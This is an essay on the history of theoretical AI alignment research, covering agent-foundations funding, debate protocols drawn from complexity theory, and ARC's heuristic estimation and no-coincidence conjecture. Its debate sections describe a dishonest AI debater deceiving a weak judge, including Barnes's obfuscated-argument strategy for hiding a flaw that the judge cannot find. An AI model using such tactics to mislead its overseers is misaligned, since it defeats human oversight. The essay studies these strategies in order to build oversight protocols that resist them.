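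Machine-learning conferences mostly accepted this work as ordinary theory. Only Kosoy's 2019 paper appeared at a meeting devoted to safety. The 2025 paper on world models was in the main programme of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the earlier one was in the main programme of ICLR in 2024, where it received an honourable mention in the outstanding paper awards. AI researchers had argued for decades over whether agents need world models, so reviewers could care about that question without caring about alignment. The papers therefore show that theorems about idealized agents can meet normal academic standards, but they are weak evidence that academics respect alignment. They are even weaker evidence about mathematicians, who did not run any of these conferences.

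### The field in 2026

Agent foundations was still small in early 2026. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March, the third in a series, on topics including logical induction, decision theory, causality and world models. The conference had places for about 35 people, the same number that MIRI's workshops had attracted in all of 2013.

Its funding prospects were much better by the summer. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a theory startup, had formed a nonprofit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $3.75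 million in 2017. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive called the new grant the organization's largest yet for technical AI safety.

The money is for a range of theory and experiments, including agent foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen names five members: himself, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. Garrabrant was the lead author of *Logical Induction*. The team plans to continue in the spirit of MIRI's old team, with projects on concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. Gillen doesn't expect the work to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and thinks delaying superintelligence is a higher priority. He hopes AI will speed up the research but isn't sure how much it will help.

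Other theorists were setting up groups too. Dellago lists AIXI Labs, which studies an ideal agent based on Solomonoff's method of prediction, and Principia, a London project that studies how modern machine-learning systems represent what they learn.

A few mathematicians had moved into alignment by then. Sequent said when it launched that Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, had given up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models learn. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, wrote an invitation to his colleagues. While he was writing it, AI models generated more than 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, which he also published. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, reportedly went to OpenAI to work on safety. None of them had entered the field to work on agent foundations in MIRI's sense.

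Most mathematicians who took an interest in AI in the summer of 2026 seem to have done so because it could do mathematics, and theorems about ideal agents seem to have had little to do with it. This is based on one academic mathematician's impression, shared in an online discussion that July. The mathematician described colleagues who feared for their careers because amateurs were using AI to prove major theorems, and said some leading researchers had left for AI companies without giving any thought to catastrophic risk. A year earlier, colleagues had reacted with disbelief to the mathematician's warnings about human extinction. Now some asked what they should do, and the mathematician had no good answer. Recruiting them to alignment seemed much harder than persuading them not to join the companies.

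### Help or distraction

Participants in the same discussion reopened an old argument about whether to present alignment as mathematics. One thought someone should organize the open problems so that mathematicians could understand them, and asked whether MIRI's earlier attempts to attract people with neat puzzles had achieved anything. Nobody named a clear success. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the five who wrote *Logical Induction*, had come to think that alignment is more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one. He doubted that anyone can direct newcomers to the parts that matter, because those parts require people to spend years on vague questions. Another participant said many of the problems were badly defined or too hard.

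If they are right, academic acceptance could do harm by rewarding people for solving the parts of the problem that are easy to state. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, made a stronger argument in 2025. In his view, company leaders will probably hold back an AI while it has safety problems they understand, so solving those problems may bring its release forward while the problems they don't understand remain.

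Thiergart argued the opposite in her dissent at MIRI. She expected building a research consensus about the risks to do more good than hoping for major regulation within a few years. Academics are unlikely to join a consensus on work they can't assess. Resolution also has a practical reason to value rigour. It wants AI systems to do much of its research, and a principled theory should make it easier to tell good directions from bad ones.

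Resolution's hiring brought the two sides into conflict. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations, then withdrew it because of political opinions he had expressed publicly. He says Geoffrey Irving, another of its founders, hoped to hire academics who were new to alignment and worried Ngo's posts would put them off. Ngo thinks this kind of caution discourages the unusual thinking that alignment needs. One commenter, who found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful, thought Resolution was right to worry. The episode is a poor test of whether academic acceptance diverts research, because many employers would hesitate over a candidate's public politics regardless of what they thought of academics.

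The published theorems are better evidence. Kosoy did not have to stop studying irreversible mistakes or incomplete hypotheses to get her papers accepted, so peer review does not always push researchers away from the questions they care about. But her questions and Richens's were already precise enough to answer with proofs. Benson-Tilsen worries about problems that nobody yet knows how to state, and a learning theory conference has no way to referee those.

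## Complexity theorists take up alignment, 2018 to 2026

Benson-Tilsen's worry matters less when a branch of mathematics has already stated the problem. A second group of alignment researchers began with such a problem from complexity theory, in which a weak judge must check the work of a powerful helper who may be lying. They thought people would soon be in the judge's position. Developers usually train AI systems by having people rate the systems' answers, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones.

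### One helper or two

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue about a question while a person decides who wins. To see what this could achieve in principle, they replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm.

This judge can answer questions in P on its own. With one helper, it can also answer questions in NP, because the helper can supply a solution, such as a colouring of a graph, for the judge to check. The helper gains nothing by lying, since a false solution fails the check. But when the helper offers no solution, the judge can't tell whether one exists.

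Adding a second helper who wants the first to lose lets the judge settle much harder questions. Suppose the judge wants to know whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. No short list of moves proves it, because the winner needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. But if two perfect players take opposite sides and play the game out, the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

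Irving and colleagues showed that optimal debates of polynomial length can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Such debates can settle no other problems, because a machine can play through all possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory.

One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob chooses a half to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

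| Numbers in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's count | How she divides it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 up to 8, 3 above |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 up to 12, 2 above |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 14, 1 above |
| 15 and 16 | 0 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |

Bob disputes the upper half each time. The judge then divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If Alice gives a false total, she has to lie about at least one of the two halves at every split, so Bob can follow the lie down to a single number. She can tell the truth throughout if her total is right, and Bob then has no false claim to find. For all the numbers up to 10<sup>100</sup>, the debate takes only 333 rounds, and the judge still does little more than addition and a test of one number.

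The same halving works for any long computation whose memory is small enough to write down, which is why the result is about PSPACE. Alice states what the machine's memory holds halfway through, Bob disputes one half of the run, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the judge has a single step to check.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Two helpers may not be necessary. By Shamir's theorem, a judge who can toss coins needs only one untrusted helper to check any problem in PSPACE. The proof uses the polynomial method that Cook mentioned in his description of P versus NP.

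Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why this does not carry over to alignment. Shamir's method needs the exact rules of the computation. Nobody has exact rules for human judgement. An AI system can only ask people questions and receive answers, so human judgement is like the oracles that Baker, Gill and Solovay studied in 1975, and Shamir's theorem is false for some oracles. Debate still works because the two helpers check each other. (*How to Avoid Debate*, a preprint from July 2026, returns to a single helper and extends its proofs to computations that use an oracle.)

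The 2018 theorem had two other faults. An honest debater might need exponentially more computing time than anyone has, and the method for long computations failed if any step involved chance, as people's answers do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras fixed both. In their protocols, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In one of their theorems, for a computation that takes T steps and S squares of memory, the honest debater needs about T log T steps, the judge needs about S log T, and a person answers the same number of questions however large T is. They also proved a version for people who may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and checked its main theorem in Lean.

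Their example is an AI system that drafts a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. People would need to read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. But the system must be able to write out its whole argument in steps that people could have checked, given enough time, so one that reached the right answer by something like intuition could not use this protocol.

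### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out the whole argument takes a lot of work, and the halving game avoids it. But the game has a serious weakness, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime. But to find which of her claims is false, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. So Alice wins, even though she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Arguments like this also turned up in experiments without anyone planning them.

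Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues changed Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the simplest case, one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob answers that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, he is off by about one point in the next round. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains almost nothing. In general, Bob can find estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, but he needs more computing than she does. The bound on his extra work includes a factor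 of 2<sup>3q</sup> for q claims, which is more than a billion when q is 10.

An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4.

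A proof in which each of q steps must be right is much less stable. If each step fails with probability ε, the whole proof can fail with probability qε, so ρ is q. The protocol saves work only when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction. Bob can defeat an unstable argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject a true claim than approve a false one.

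Their first version had an error in the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen of Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors. Their correction is better evidence of theorists' interest than an invitation or a grant, because they must have read the proof closely and thought it worth fixing.

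### Optimal play and trained models

The theorems are about ideal debates, and it is unclear how much they imply about real ones. They treat the judge as an algorithm, but a human judge can be tired or swayed by flattery, and training a neural network to win debates is not guaranteed to produce the best possible strategy. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2018, calling their complexity results "analogies only". Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they regarded as a question for experiments. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studied the same question with a mathematical model of debate.

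The 2025 theorem partly answers the objection. It applies when Alice has settled on her best strategy, given that Bob will reply to it as well as he can. If her arguments also almost always meet the two assumptions, she gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε can be small. Developers could also check Alice's average reward. If she can't find arguments of the required kind, it stays below a known threshold, so they would at least know that training had failed. But the theorem doesn't show that training ever leads Alice to her best strategy.

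Resolution, Irving's nonprofit, concedes most of this. It does not expect to prove guarantees for neural networks. Instead, it plans to prove them under stated assumptions about training, then change how people train models to make those assumptions as close to true as possible. It also accepts that debate is useless if its safe outcomes "cannot be reached by practical training", and hopes that learning theorists can determine which ones can be. The plan is reasonable, but it offers no assurance about today's models.

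The experiments are encouraging but limited. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. Debaters who revealed six pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Later experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, or could read only briefly. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found no benefit in 2022. Julian Michael and colleagues found one the next year with the same set of questions. They thought the results differed because their debates were longer, their judge could ask questions, and the gap between what the judge and the debaters knew was larger. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters helps too.

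In all the story experiments, the judge could have settled the question by reading the story, so these experiments test whether debate can make up for missing information. Alignment researchers worry about the case where the judge cannot understand the answer. It is harder to test whether debate can make up for that, because the experimenters need to know the right answer themselves.

### Presuming independence

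Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. ARC aims to predict a network's behaviour from its internal structure, whereas debate treats an AI system as a black box that produces arguments. The behaviour of a large network is far too complicated for proofs, so Christiano looked for something weaker than a proof that still follows definite rules.

Mathematicians already reason this way. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use the example of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can presume they are independent and multiply the probabilities. This gives about one chance in 85 that both are prime, or roughly one pair between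 10,000 and 10,100.

That range in fact contains four pairs, the first being 10,007 and 10,009. Some of the difference is luck, and some comes from connections that the estimate ignored. For example, if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Luck matters less over longer ranges. For numbers below a million, the corrected estimate is about 8,250 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

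The presumption can also fail completely. It predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, but one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Any estimate of this kind may therefore need revising when somebody notices a new connection.

Christiano and colleagues asked for a program, called a heuristic estimator, that does this systematically. It takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They listed six properties it should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, repeating an argument should not change the estimate, and it should presume independence unless an argument gives a reason not to.

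One simple candidate, an estimator that always guesses the midpoint of the proven range, can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else is known about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the four must add up to 1. The estimator guesses 1/2 for each, which adds up to 2. Presuming independence gives 1/4 for each, which adds up to 1 as required.

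Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Logical induction learns its probabilities from earlier proofs, whereas a heuristic estimator has to base its estimates on arguments.

For alignment, the main use would be to predict rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million tests will probably miss it, but someone who understood how the model works might be able to estimate the risk. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher described methods that use a model's internals to estimate such risks better than simple sampling does. The team then studied small networks with random weights, which are easier to analyse.

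### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan works only if networks' behaviour can be explained. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from ARC, tries to turn the belief that it can into a precise conjecture. The paper starts from a remark by Gowers, the mathematician who had commented on MIRI's first result. He said that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

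The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none would is less than 1 in 10<sup>444</sup>.

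ARC conjectured that a polynomial-time checker exists with two properties:

- For every circuit with this coincidence, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the checker accepts.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

An earlier version used circuits that always output 1. It was useless, because a checker could run the circuit on a few random inputs and needed no explanation.

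The figure of 99 per cent keeps the conjecture plausible. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few theorists believe. It would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem has a short proof, just as every "yes" answer does. A short reduction from satisfiability shows why. Given conditions on n variables, build a circuit that reads its first n bits as values for the variables. It leaves the last n bits alone if the values meet the conditions and flips them all if they don't. An input that ends in n zeros then keeps its zeros exactly when its first n bits are a solution, so the circuit has the coincidence exactly when there is no solution. (ARC's footnote has this last step the wrong way round.)

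Unlike MIRI, ARC openly wanted theorists' approval. It argued in its post that complexity theorists "ought to find our conjecture really compelling and deep". ARC invited them to refute the conjecture and admitted that a refutation might make it change direction.

Some people took up the invitation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) replaced circuits with neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, so that a coincidence would be surprising. They showed that very wide networks have this property if and only if the function applied at each unit averages zero over normally distributed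 inputs. The function most commonly used, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so it has to be shifted down first.

Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may be too hard to find. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that he is confident good explanations exist, but he sees a less than 50 per cent chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and thinks that if ARC fails, it may well know within a year.

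### The theorists and their funding

Christiano trained as a complexity theorist. He studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a course project led to a paper on quantum money with Aaronson, and then took a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety. Aaronson remarked that he was following his own student in bringing complexity theory into AI safety, when students usually follow their teachers.

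Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, argued in a May 2023 talk that to make progress, a science needs data or a clear mathematical theory, "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". In his slides for the talk, *Reform AI Alignment*, he wrote that alignment had lacked both until very recently. He listed places to start, including hidden backdoors in neural networks and watermarks that identify text written by AI. These problems are narrower than MIRI's, but a theorist could start on them immediately.

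Most of this work came out as preprints or online posts, though the 2023 debate paper also appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. None of it seems to have appeared in a mathematics journal, so there was not yet much evidence that alignment had earned respect beyond what the theorists already had when they joined.

The British government funded more such work through the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with over £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. The institute chose research areas that it thought the safety community underrated. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists them from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity theory.

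By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields including mathematics and learning theory. The applications show that academics will work on alignment when someone pays for it, but they are weaker evidence of respect than Chen, Li and Xun's repair of a proof. The government promised a second round in its February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the institute expected to open it in the summer. The institute later dropped that plan, and its page for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it still expects to offer other academic grants.
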